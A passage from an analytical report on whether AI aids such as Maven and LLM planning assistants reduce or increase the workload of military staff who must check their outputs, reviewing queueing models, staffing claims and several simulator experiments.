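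Cummings and Mitchell then examined where the time goes. Their 12 participants, most of them military officers or cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers gave three people each of the following aids:

- a table of the schedule in text
- the same schedule as a coloured timeline
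- the timeline plus computer recommendations for avoiding busy periods
- the timeline plus automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated how many drones one person could handle with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

capacity = N / (I + W) + 1

where N is how long a drone can go without attention, I is how long the operator takes to deal with it, and W is how long it waits for the operator to start. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. If it never has to wait, one person can handle 9/3 + 1, or four drones. If it waits 3 minutes each time, capacity falls to 9/6 + 1, or two and a half.

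In the harder sessions, including the waits lowered estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid, with the smallest drop under automatic firing. Most of the waiting (63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones) came from operators not realising that a drone needed them, rather than from queues behind other drones. Someone checking AI outputs may similarly lose more by overlooking an urgent item than by being slow with the ones already open.

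The recommendations were meant to prevent overload, but people who received them had significantly longer queues in the harder sessions than people with automatic firing. When the people receiving recommendations had no specific task, they became absorbed in fixing busy periods the computer predicted and lost track of the drones. Following a recommendation sometimes solved one scheduling conflict but created another. This is the study's closest parallel to checking AI output, but Cummings and Mitchell did not measure the time people spent evaluating the advice separately from the time they spent acting on it.

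With three people per aid, one unusually good or bad participant could have changed the ranking, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Their method also counted an operator as unaware of a problem if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing the software could record, so it would have counted someone thinking hard about what to do as unaware.

A larger experiment supports the general pattern. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had 74 people supervise a mixed team of simulated unmanned vehicles. The busier the operators were, the longer their lapses in attention kept vehicles waiting. In the simple queueing model, the operator always starts the next item immediately, so the model probably underestimates waits at high utilisation.

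None of these experiments isolated the effect of checking AI outputs. They varied the number of vehicles, the pace of events or the kind of aid, and their operators mostly planned routes and chose targets. The 70% limit is a reasonable warning level for a unit planning its staffing, but nobody has established it for people who compare AI claims with evidence. The limit could be lower for that work if it takes more concentration, or higher if the items can safely wait.

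### Why a more accurate model may leave as much to check

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes every year, operators still have to check just as many items, because they do not know in advance which ones contain errors. Checking a correct item takes about as long as checking a wrong one. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and nothing else changes, the operator does the same number of checks and finds half as many mistakes.

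A more accurate model may also produce more items to check. Suppose the old model sent 20 items an hour with 10% wrong, and the new one sends 40 with 5% wrong. Both produce two errors an hour. If each check takes two minutes, the operator could check everything from the old model but can check only 30 of the new model's 40 items. Even if every check works perfectly, an error now gets through every two hours on average, whereas none did before.

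Naito sets out the costs of reviewing one item in more detail, dividing them into three parts:

| Part | What the reviewer does | Effect of a more accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decides what kind of statement it is, and so what standard applies | None, because a general-purpose model can still produce any kind |
| Judgment | Evaluates the statement by that standard | Time tends to fall, largely because reviewers check less |
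| Response | Acts on the result, for example by revising a plan | None per item, and more accepted items mean more responses |

Triage is easy to overlook. The Karsa summary had an observation, an identification, an engineering claim and a forecast in four similar sentences, and the analyst had to recognise the last as a forecast before looking for support. The output of a vision model that only labels vehicles needs almost no triage, so this burden applies mainly to language models. Response also burdens staff, but that burden comes from acting on information and would exist even if a person had written the summary.

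Some of the judgment has little to do with accuracy. According to Summers, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. A strike on a correctly identified commander may still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. The policy adviser has to weigh these risks however accurate the identification is, and has to do so more often when targets are identified faster.

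Naito also argues that hiring cannot solve the problem for long if the volume of work grows by a percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by 2.6 years. The mathematics is sound, but Naito applies it only to fields where anyone may submit material, such as patents and court filings. A headquarters can turn off a feed or raise the threshold for an alert, so it is closer to a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, a case Naito excludes. An enemy can add to the queue with decoys, but this falls far short of unlimited submissions. Naito's breakdown of the checking work is therefore more useful for military purposes than the growth forecast, although it is also theoretical, and Naito has not measured how long each part takes.

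### Doubt and responsibility as extra work

Intelligence analysts may spend effort on an AI output even when they do not formally check it. Okkonen, Hyytiäinen and colleagues, in *Information ergonomics and cognitive dissonance by AI in HUMINT/OSINT processes*, studied human intelligence (information from people) and open-source intelligence (information from public sources). Operators designed methods for filtering, organising and recognising material, outside developers built them, and the team used them to reanalyse intelligence data. The tools could improve situation awareness, but when operators questioned the AI's accuracy, the tools could also cause cognitive dissonance (the strain of holding conflicting beliefs), which added to the operators' mental load.

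The finding rests on expert assessment and concerns only doubt, which is one reason to check among others. Okkonen and colleagues consider trust crucial for avoiding the extra load. But trust would make the work feel lighter whether or not the AI was reliable, and an analyst is right to doubt a wrong summary.

Cummings and colleagues describe a related difficulty in earlier research with military personnel. They report preliminary results from two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Users generally agreed that the detailed display caused excessive workload. The other display was graphical and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. It required less reading, but users felt it gave them too little detail to understand the problem completely, so they lacked some of what they needed to judge the result.

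The clearest accounts of how responsibility creates work come from software engineering. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company about a year after it introduced AI tools. The company makes software for health, tax and other government services, where a failure can have legal or safety consequences. One participant reviewed AI output line by line because he would have to answer for it. Another said that without responsibility for the code, the work "would be a lot faster". A third said of AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong."

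That last remark does not fit easily with the view that checking always adds more work than AI saves, since the engineer felt both effects at once. The interviews do support the narrower idea that people who must answer for an output put more work into verifying it, but they cannot show how much more, because Alami and colleagues did not measure workload. They also make no causal claim and interviewed only volunteers from one company.

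The link between responsibility and effort probably carries over to military staff, who answer for graver mistakes, but the amount of effort may differ. An engineer can run the code, wait a day to ask a colleague, and often undo a bad release. The analyst at the Karsa bridge can't run a test to learn which battalion is in the woods, and may have to report before anyone can find out. Military checks could therefore be harder than the engineers' checks, or shorter because time runs out.

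### Whether operators can check only what matters

The main objection to this argument is that nobody needs to check everything. Celik and Al-Hashimi, who take the burden of verification seriously, accept that "attempting exhaustive verification would bring progress to a halt". They recommend checking at "decision gates", the points where someone is about to rely on a claim. Until then, a claim can stay unverified as long as everyone can see it is provisional. If the brigade is only deciding whether to send a drone over the woods, the analyst needs to confirm the location but can check the battalion's name later.

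If prioritising lets half of 40 hourly items go unchecked, utilisation falls from 1.33 to 0.67. Sorting all 40 at 20 seconds each adds about 13 minutes, which raises utilisation to 0.89. The operator can now keep up, but utilisation is still above 70% and leaves under seven minutes an hour for anything else. Software that routed only the riskier items to a person could reduce the sorting.

Operators also have to sort items correctly. They can often see how much would depend on an item, but not whether it is wrong. A claim that was harmless when the analyst skipped it may later appear in a plan without its provisional label. Celik and Al-Hashimi call these undone checks verification debt. The checks are harder to do later, because people forget where a claim came from and have built other conclusions on it.

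The objection is still strong for intelligence summaries and routine alerts. Staff ignored most of their data before AI arrived, and an unchecked summary of a quiet sector may do no harm. The objection is much weaker for target nominations, where the next step may be a strike. Each nomination that goes forward is a decision gate, and under the proposed US law the operator could choose the order of the checks but could not skip any.

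A commander could still add qualified people, accept fewer nominations or let them wait. Overload is therefore avoidable even here, but the last two options give up some of the speed and scale that armed forces bought the software for.

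## The case that AI saves more effort than checking costs

Supporters of military AI point out that operators were overloaded before it arrived. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and that some of it was never viewed. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. With that much material, the alternative to an imperfect AI detection is often no review at all.

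Much of the old work was also gathering data rather than analysing it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, halving the time spent gathering data would free almost four hours of an eight-hour day, enough for a lot of checking. Cukor's figures are an impression rather than a measurement, and he has an obvious interest in the programme's reputation, but the argument would hold even if the ratio were much less extreme.

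The same software can also make checking easier. CSIS writes that before Maven, analysts might consult several disconnected systems, including printouts from terminals in different places, whereas Maven shows all these sources on one map. A shared map would have shortened the search for sources in the Karsa bridge case. CSIS also describes validating AI labels in Maven as "quick and straightforward". That is plausible for a box around a vehicle, but CSIS gives no timings.

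*To Offload or Not to Offload* (Lindauer, 2026) makes the general argument that working memory is limited, so if AI takes over draining tasks that need little judgment, people have more of it left for tasks that need a lot. Lindauer quotes the US Army's description of a network of sensor vehicles that identify and locate threats and so "reduce the cognitive load on soldiers". This is the Army's aim for the system, and neither Lindauer nor the quoted passage gives a workload measurement. Lindauer also asks whether offloading creates new work, such as writing prompts.

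### When checking pays for itself

All this suggests that confirming a product usually takes less effort than making it. AI saves time when

review time + (share of outputs found faulty × repair time) < time to do the work by hand

Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to write a report without AI. With AI, the analyst spends 8 minutes reviewing each draft, and one draft in ten needs a 25-minute repair. Repairs add an average of 2.5 minutes per report, so each report takes an average of 10.5 minutes, 65% less than without AI.

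The model doesn't have to be very good to save time. With these times, using AI would take as long as writing by hand only if the analyst found faults in 88% of the drafts. If the fault rate stayed at 10%, each review could take up to 27.5 minutes before the saving disappeared. The saving may be larger in practice, because a careful headquarters would have someone review handwritten reports too.

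But the formula includes only the faults that the analyst finds. Suppose the analyst skims each draft in 2 minutes and catches only a fifth of the faulty ones. The average time falls to 2.5 minutes, but 8% of all reports go out with an undetected fault. Skimming saves 8 minutes a report, so it is worthwhile only if each missed fault takes up less than 100 minutes of other people's time. That may be true of a routine supply report, but a missed fault in a target nomination could lead to a death.

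Saving time doesn't necessarily reduce mental workload. Ten minutes of reconciling contradictory evidence can be harder than half an hour of copying map references.

Pfaff agrees that having a model draft and people validate can make sense, but only if the model can do the calculations that accurate planning requires. Some products also offer little to check them against. It's unclear, for example, when a review of a forecast of the enemy's intentions would be finished. A forecast written by staff has the same problem, but the people who wrote it at least know which of its assumptions they were unsure about.

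### What happens when the number of products grows

Suppose the analyst used to have one report to write and now receives three AI drafts in the same period. Reviewing and repairing all three takes 31.5 minutes, slightly more than the 30 minutes it took to write the one report, so the analyst no longer saves any time.

Compared with writing three reports by hand, AI still saves 58.5 minutes. The headquarters gets three times as many reports from the same analyst, who is about as busy as before. A commander who counts reports would be right to say that AI saves effort, and the analyst would be right to say that it doesn't. The answer depends partly on whether the volume of work stays constant. If it does, the analyst's utilisation falls by 65% and the long waits in the earlier queueing calculation mostly disappear. If it grows more than about 2.9-fold, the analyst is busier than before AI.

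Armed forces have increased the volume. CSIS reports that US forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as had been possible before Maven. If the number of reports in the example also rose tenfold and the staff did not grow, the analyst would have to finish each one in 3 minutes to be no busier than before. Repairs average 2.5 minutes per report, leaving 30 seconds for the review.

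### Why armed forces want the speed

This growth is deliberate, because armed forces want AI mainly to help them act before the enemy does. Pfaff cites a 2021 paper by the US Army's chief of staff on "decision dominance", which means being quicker than the enemy at every step from noticing something to acting on it. In targeting, the side that completes these steps first has the advantage. An unplanned target may move out of range or hide while staff work out who should strike it, so even a correct answer can come too late to be useful. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026), an article about the Army's V Corps from DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls "radical compression of the decision-making cycle" the most significant benefit of AI.

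Speed could reduce the need for some checks. If twelve hours pass between finding a vehicle and firing at it, someone has to confirm that it is still there.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps cut the time needed for a "digital target pass" from 743 minutes in 2020 to under one minute by 2024. In the 2020 pass, during the first of a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps used satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, then sent the data to a Marine missile system. These are elapsed times, though, and much of the 743 minutes may have been waiting. They don't show how long anyone worked on the target or whether anyone checked it.

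Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes Army leaders' further goal of making 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Twenty people sharing these equally would each have 72 seconds per decision. That is long enough to look at a box labelled "tank", but reviewing every decision for 8 minutes, as in the example, would take about 133 people working without a break.

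### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about how much labour Maven saves also comes from Probasco's report. According to the report, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco's team studied how the Army and its contractors built the software. They interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. Probasco gives no reference for the staffing comparison and doesn't say whether "performance" means speed, accuracy or the number of targets.

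The two headcounts may not cover the same kind of unit. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a US Air Force article by Orban from the time of the war, describes the 2003 cell as part of the Combined Air Operations Center on the Arabian Peninsula. The entire centre had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, so the figure of 2,000 probably counts everyone in the centre, not just the cell. Most of the centre's work was not time-sensitive targeting. Air Force Magazine (2003) reports that the coalition made some 20,000 individual strikes, but attacked only 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 "dynamic" ones.

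The 20 people in the corps's cell, by contrast, were taking part in exercises against practice targets. The headcount also seems to leave out people who helped them. Developers, technicians and testers joined the exercises, and at least 21 companies worked on the software. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it, so people outside the cell did at least some of the checking and repair.

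The claim has changed as others have repeated it. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco as saying that Maven reduced the time needed to target accurately "by a factor of 100", but Probasco compared numbers of staff, not times. Pfaff, who observed the corps's experiments over four years, writes only that the work had previously required "significantly more people".

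Other comparisons with the Iraq war give very different savings:

| Source of the claim | Before | With Maven | Reduction in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps | The staff needed to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war | One-tenth of that staff | 10-fold |
| Probasco | More than 2,000 staff | About 20 | About 100-fold |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | 50 to 100 people for six months, for about 1,000 targets | One person for two weeks, for twice as many targets | 1,300- to 2,600-fold per target |

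O'Callaghan's figure comes from a classified study, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which cites The Economist. Sankar, whose company sells the software, gave his figures in a Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! quotes. On those figures, one person working 80 hours over two weeks would have 2.4 minutes per target for both planning and checking. The three comparisons concern different tasks, so they could all be true, but their wide range shows how little anyone has established. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that many claims about military AI's effectiveness "remain untested".

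Even a fair headcount would not measure how hard each person works. Suppose 2,000 people are each busy for half of every hour, doing 1,000 hours of work between them, and software removes 98% of that work. If 20 people do the remaining 20 hours, each is busy every minute. The organisation uses far less labour, but each remaining person's utilisation has doubled from 50% to 100%, well above the 70% at which performance suffered in the drone studies.

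Probasco does not report workload ratings or missed errors for either group. The study compares work with the software to work without it, two decades apart, so it can't isolate the effort of checking. Even O'Callaghan's tenfold reduction would be large, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that Maven removes a lot of manual work from a headquarters, but not that the people who remain have an easier job.

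### From assembling information to judging it

Recent US Army writing describes AI as changing the work more than reducing it. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) expects machines eventually to handle most questions about where the enemy is and how strong each side is. Soldiers will instead spend more time "interpreting, challenging, and adapting machine-generated output" and forming hypotheses about what the enemy intends. Commanders will have to decide which functions to delegate and which judgments to keep.

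In the longer monograph, Pfaff writes that soldiers will need "cognitive agility", the ability to move easily between their own experience and the probabilities a model produces, and will have to notice when a model no longer suits the situation. To help them, Pfaff proposes 13 measures of how well people and software together fit their environment, and suggests that commanders and staff rescore all of them in every decision cycle. To score the plausibility of a hypothesis, for instance, they would list rival hypotheses, choose and weight the relevant variables, and judge how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. This might well improve decisions, but the time it took would count as review time in the net-saving condition.

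The saving could also shrink over time. Pfaff, drawing on a book by John Zerilli and colleagues, warns that relying on AI can erode the skills people need to judge its output. An analyst who has written hundreds of reports by hand may spot a bad draft in 8 minutes, while a successor who has only reviewed drafts might need longer or find fewer faults. Pfaff argues for this effect but does not measure it in military staff.

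Training for the new role is still at an early stage. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (2026), senior instructors are developing a standardised eight-hour course for Maven operators, and the training lead says units are receiving the system so fast that instructors have to teach it as quickly as possible. Eight hours may be enough to learn the software, but probably not to learn when to doubt its account of an enemy's plans. In the past, officers developed some of that judgment by assembling the picture themselves, and Maven now does much of that work.

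## Whether measured workload rises or falls when an AI aid is added

Few experiments have measured mental workload in a military task both with and without an AI aid, and their results differ. People guarding a simulated site rated their workload somewhat higher when a language model suggested what to do next. In a simulated convoy, lookouts reported the same workload with and without target-detection software, while drivers reported much less workload when their vehicles drove themselves. These experiments only compare work with and without an aid, so none of them separately measures the effort of checking the aid's output.

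### An assistant that suggested the next step

The experiment closest to checking AI plans comes from CAE, a simulation and training company, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten CAE employees, none of whom reported any military experience, protected a simulated secure site. Each directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle to respond to intruders, attacks, environmental hazards and false alarms.

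To investigate a threat, the participant sent a unit to it and received a text message describing what the unit had found. For example, after sending the drone to a suspicious person near the fence, the participant might learn that the person was a lost civilian. The participant then had to send whichever units could resolve the problem, in this case the security guard.

The assistant combined three OpenAI models. One wrote a plan for the whole scenario at the start, another read the simulation's event log and suggested a next step within about ten seconds of a change, and a third answered typed questions. The suggestions appeared as text in a separate window on the same monitor. Participants made all the decisions and could ignore the assistant.

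Each participant completed four scenarios, one low-demand and one high-demand with the assistant and one of each without it, in an order that varied between participants. Five threats appeared one after another in the low-demand scenarios, while the high-demand ones had fourteen, and several could be active at once. Participants filled in a weighted NASA-TLX after each scenario.

| Average | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
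|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Temporal demand (0 to 100) | 30.5 | 53.0 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds before a threat was investigated | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Seconds looking at the simulation | 362.5 | 269.1 | 386.3 | 312.3 |
| Seconds looking at event messages | 112.7 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 64.7 |
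| Seconds looking at the assistant | | 108.9 | | 91.8 |

Workload rose by 12.3 points with the assistant at low demand and by 4.8 points at high demand. Without the assistant, increasing the number of threats from five to fourteen raised it by 27.3 points. The assistant's overall effect on workload was not statistically significant (p = .087). If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. The effect on temporal demand, the feeling of time pressure, was significant (p = .019).

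The clearest harm was that people investigated fewer threats. At high demand, participants looked into about 11.7 of the 14 threats without the assistant and 9.4 with it. They resolved just under six either way, so the assistant did not stop them from finishing work they had begun. But with the assistant, about two more threats on the map remained unexplained, and each might have been an attack or a lost civilian. The average response times do not reflect this loss, because uninvestigated threats have no response time.

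Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their viewing time on the assistant, and the time they spent looking at the simulation fell by 26% at low demand and 19% at high demand. They seldom asked the assistant anything. They averaged about five exchanges with it per scenario, four of which were simple replies such as "yes" to an offer of more detail. This suggests that the extra burden came mainly from watching the assistant and reading its output. Price and colleagues attribute the burden partly to dense text that participants had to read in full sentences.

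Participants also spent about a third less time on the event messages. These contained the units' own reports, the obvious evidence for checking a suggestion, so participants who checked carefully should have spent at least as long on them as before. Some may still have checked, since participants who investigated fewer threats also received fewer messages. Still, the drop makes reading the AI's output a likelier cause of the extra load than verifying it.

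The assistant wrongly placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where the map showed water, and told a participant that more armed units were available when there was only one. Price and colleagues judged most of the suggestions credible, but they did not score the assistant's accuracy or report whether anyone acted on a false statement.

The participants were also learning the simulator and the assistant in the same 90-minute session. They may not have needed advice, since the usual solution was simply to send a suitable unit and leave it there. A trained watchstander with a harder problem might have gained more from the assistant. The models (o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o) date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But if they wrote as much text, people would still have to look away from the map to read it.

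### Statistics that do not match

Some of the statistics printed in the CAE and Dstl study cannot be right. The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the ordinary scatter in the scores, and a value below 1 gives no sign of an effect. For time spent looking at the simulation, Price and colleagues report F = 0.36 with p < .001, but an F that small corresponds to a p of about .55.

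The mistake looks like a copying error. The printed averages and standard deviations give an F of about 26 for the assistant's effect on this measure, and about 0.35 for a different test of whether that effect changed with the level of demand. The p-value is therefore probably correct, and the F beside it probably belongs to the other test.

Treating the 40 workload scores as if they came from 40 people reproduces the reported p-value almost exactly, but the scores came from ten people who gave four each. This method loses the benefit of comparing people with themselves, and a proper analysis could make the evidence for a rise either stronger or weaker. By the same rough method, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 18, so a large reduction in workload from this assistant looks unlikely, at least for novices.

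The paired comparisons, which compare each person's results with and without the assistant, are more reliable. They support the drop in threats investigated at high demand (p = .006 after correction for multiple comparisons) and the shift in gaze. No significant paired result showed a rise in overall workload. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the assistant distracted these ten people, but only suggestive evidence that it made the work feel harder.

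Threats resolved and response times were similar across conditions, but there was a large drop in threats investigated. The paper's conclusion still describes performance as comparable.

### Soldiers who received cues to switch tasks

The 28 US soldiers in Mullins and Fiore's experiment performed better relative to the workload they reported when they had the task-switching aid. They worked in two teams, each made up of two squads of seven. The commander, three drivers and three gunners in each squad crewed one combat vehicle and controlled two robotic ones. The aid's cues might prompt a robotic vehicle's driver to keep watch for another vehicle instead, or a commander to call a standard manoeuvre.

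On average, the aid raised the efficiency score (performance minus workload, both standardised) by 0.54 standard deviations. One team's score rose only slightly, from −0.27 to −0.07, while the other's rose from −0.70 to 0.00. The second team's members knew each other less well, and Mullins and Fiore infer that the aid made up for their poor coordination. This is plausible, but the two teams could have differed in many other ways.

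Efficiency could have risen even if workload also rose. If missions became faster by one standard deviation and workload rose by 0.46, the score would improve by 0.54, the same as if mission times stayed the same and workload fell by 0.54. Mullins and Fiore do not publish the workload ratings separately, so readers cannot tell which happened. But they write that performance improved "above and beyond the increases to individual workload", which suggests that the ratings went up.

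The effect is also probably less statistically certain than it appears. All 14 members of a team shared the same mission time, so the study has only 20 separate measurements of performance, ten per team. The analysis accounted for repeated ratings by the same soldier but not for teammates sharing a mission time.

Recordings of the soldiers' speech offer some indirect evidence about load. With the aid, the soldiers spoke in a more positive tone and used more words that indicate reflection, as in "I don't think that's a good idea here". Mullins and Fiore interpret the positive tone as a sign of spare mental capacity, because people under heavy load tend to make fewer supportive remarks. The reflective remarks might also have been discussions of whether to follow the software's suggestions, which would be a form of evaluation but not necessarily a check against independent evidence.

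### Drivers and lookouts in a convoy

The largest of these experiments separates an aid that gives information from automation that does a job. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, put 240 people from around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, into 40 teams of six. Only three participants had served in the military. Each team drove a simulated three-vehicle convoy, with a driver and a lookout in every vehicle, and searched for assigned targets such as a particular car or cyclist.

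The lookouts also had to watch a changing series of shapes on a tablet and tap it whenever a shape matched a description such as "orange hexagon". This second task imitated the constant monitoring that military staff do.

Teams completed four 16-minute drives in random order. In one, they had no assistance. In another, the vehicles drove themselves, but drivers had to stay ready to take over. In a third, an object detection system helped the lookout in the lead vehicle by drawing a box around the target on a camera view and sounding an alert. The remaining drive combined both kinds of assistance.

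After each drive, participants completed a version of the NASA-TLX that replaced performance and frustration with emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance. Averaging the six ratings that Stevenson reports for each group gives these scores:

| Drive | Drivers' workload | Lookouts' workload |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 41.2 | 48.1 |
| Object detection | 40.4 | 48.7 |
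| Vehicle automation | 31.5 | 48.0 |
| Both | 33.0 | 48.6 |

Vehicle automation, which took over the steering, lowered the drivers' workload by almost 10 points. Most of the fall came from physical demand, effort and having to monitor their own performance. Mental demand dropped modestly, from 52.3 to 46.1, which accounts for only about a tenth of the total fall.

The automation was supposed to free drivers to help look for targets. Stevenson interprets the fall in self-monitoring as a sign that drivers took less part in the search. If so, their workload was low partly because they had stopped doing some of the work. The paper gives no figures for targets found or missed, which would show whether the team's search suffered.

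The detector barely changed the lookouts' average workload score, which rose by about half a point. This average covers three people per team, and only the lead lookout had the detector, so it could dilute a change in the lead's workload. If the other two lookouts' workload stayed the same, the lead's rose by less than two points, so there is no sign that the detector reduced it.

A likely explanation is that the detector's alerts could shorten the search for a target but did not remove any of the lookouts' duties. The lookouts still had to see a target for themselves before marking it as identified. In every drive, whether or not the detector was working, the lead lookout also had to tap the target on the detector's tablet as a second confirmation. The shapes kept appearing as well.

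Lookouts reported workload scores of 48.1 without assistance and 48.0 when the vehicles drove themselves. The gap between lookouts and drivers widened because the drivers' workload fell. The scores do not support Stevenson's argument that automating the vehicles shifted more of the burden onto lookouts.

### Experiments with part of the comparison

Trained military analysts would be better subjects than simulator novices, but the one recent study of them has not yet measured their workload with an AI aid. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant that answers questions from Brazilian Air Force manuals. Four of the force's image analysts wrote a reconnaissance report without it and rated the workload at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. Mental demand was rated highest, at 6.0 out of 7. These ratings show only that the task is hard without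 the assistant, although Dantas and colleagues say the results strongly support the case for one. They plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the assistant.

The analysts and the software also answered the same ten multiple-choice questions on the manual. Three analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The software got eight right in 7.1 minutes.

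The software took that time when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write a short justification, which an analyst would need to check the answer, the same model took 20.3 minutes. The fastest analyst had finished in 15 minutes with the same score. A faster computer than the test laptop would close this gap, but someone would still have to find the two wrong answers.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment in which software advised people controlling a group of drones. Its designers acknowledged that the advice would add tasks, but predicted that overall mental demand would stay about the same. Operators believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it, but this belief is not a measure of workload. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an improvement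 but not a decline. Operators also completed the scenarios in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

Workload scores can mislead when read alone. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that factory production line operators had a lower mental workload as automation increased, but also became less able to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. A military unit that judged an aid by its workload score alone might choose the version that left its staff least prepared for an error.

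The other study, *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, tested a program that guides the treatment of badly injured patients, which it does not call AI. Workload averaged 35.0 in 30 simulated emergencies with the program and 34.7 in ten without it, and performance did not improve. Different people took part with and without the program, and the unaided group had only seven members, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, many participants found the suggestions plausible, and several said they felt more confident, so users' approval of an aid is poor evidence that it reduces their workload.

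### The military tasks compared

The table compares these results with those from Yu and colleagues' naval firefighting experiment. The studies used different versions of the workload questionnaire, so only the direction of each change is comparable.

| Study | Participants | Output | Could it be wrong? | Was checking required? | Workload with the aid | Performance with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
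| Price and colleagues | 10 civilians | Suggested next steps, in text | Yes, with some false statements | No | Higher, but not significantly | Fewer threats investigated at high demand, as many resolved |
| Mullins and Fiore | 28 US soldiers | Cues to switch tasks or call manoeuvres | Error rate not given | No, but commanders had to judge suggestions | Not given separately | Better relative to workload |
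| Stevenson, object detection | 120 lookouts, 40 with the detector | Boxes and sounds marking targets | Error rate not given | Yes, with or without the detector | No change | Not given |
| Stevenson, vehicle automation | 120 drivers | None, as the vehicle drove itself | Error rate not given | Drivers had to stay ready to take over | About 10 points lower | Not given |
| Dantas and colleagues | 4 Brazilian analysts | Answers from a manual | Yes, 2 of 10 wrong | Not yet tested | Measured only without the aid | Not yet tested |
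| Yu and colleagues | 33 novices | Firefighting instructions | Errors not part of the test | No | No significant change | 9% to 17% better |

### What might explain the differences

Workload clearly fell in only one of the military experiments, and there the machine took over a whole job. The drivers stopped steering, whereas the convoy's lookouts still had to find and confirm targets. The people guarding the secure site still had to read reports, choose units and send them out, and their assistant only offered an opinion on this work. Whether the machine takes over a whole job is the most convincing explanation of the pattern, and it also fits the factory study, where workload fell as automation increased. But this explanation rests on comparing very different experiments, and nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of help with the same task.

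The form of the output could also explain the difference. Reading sentences takes longer than seeing a box around a target, and workload rose with the text assistant but not with the detector. In Yu and colleagues' fairer test, where the same people received both text and speech, speech worked best but NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly. The effect of format on felt workload is therefore still uncertain.

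Trained soldiers may cope better than novices because they already know their main job and have only the aid to learn. Mullins and Fiore's soldiers do not settle this, because their workload may have risen too. Scielzo and Lin (2025) could have tested it directly in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, where they gave the same aid to 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. They collected NASA-TLX workload ratings but do not compare them between the two groups.

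Where the output appears may matter as well. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, had 25 students, most of them in officer training or with military service, command three simulated drones protecting a convoy. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. A message or a flashing box appeared on the main map only if they missed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, for three seconds.

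Performance improved significantly with these cues, yet 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. This is almost the opposite of the CAE and Dstl result, where a text window drew people's eyes from the map and they investigated fewer threats. The two results support putting help inside the display operators already use.

This study is less informative about checking because its cues reported events that had actually happened in the simulation, so participants did not have to judge whether a drone had really been lost. An AI system that inferred the loss from patchy radio contact would sometimes be wrong, and a cue that people followed without noticing it could then be dangerous. Jei and colleagues also set out to improve decisions, not to reduce workload.

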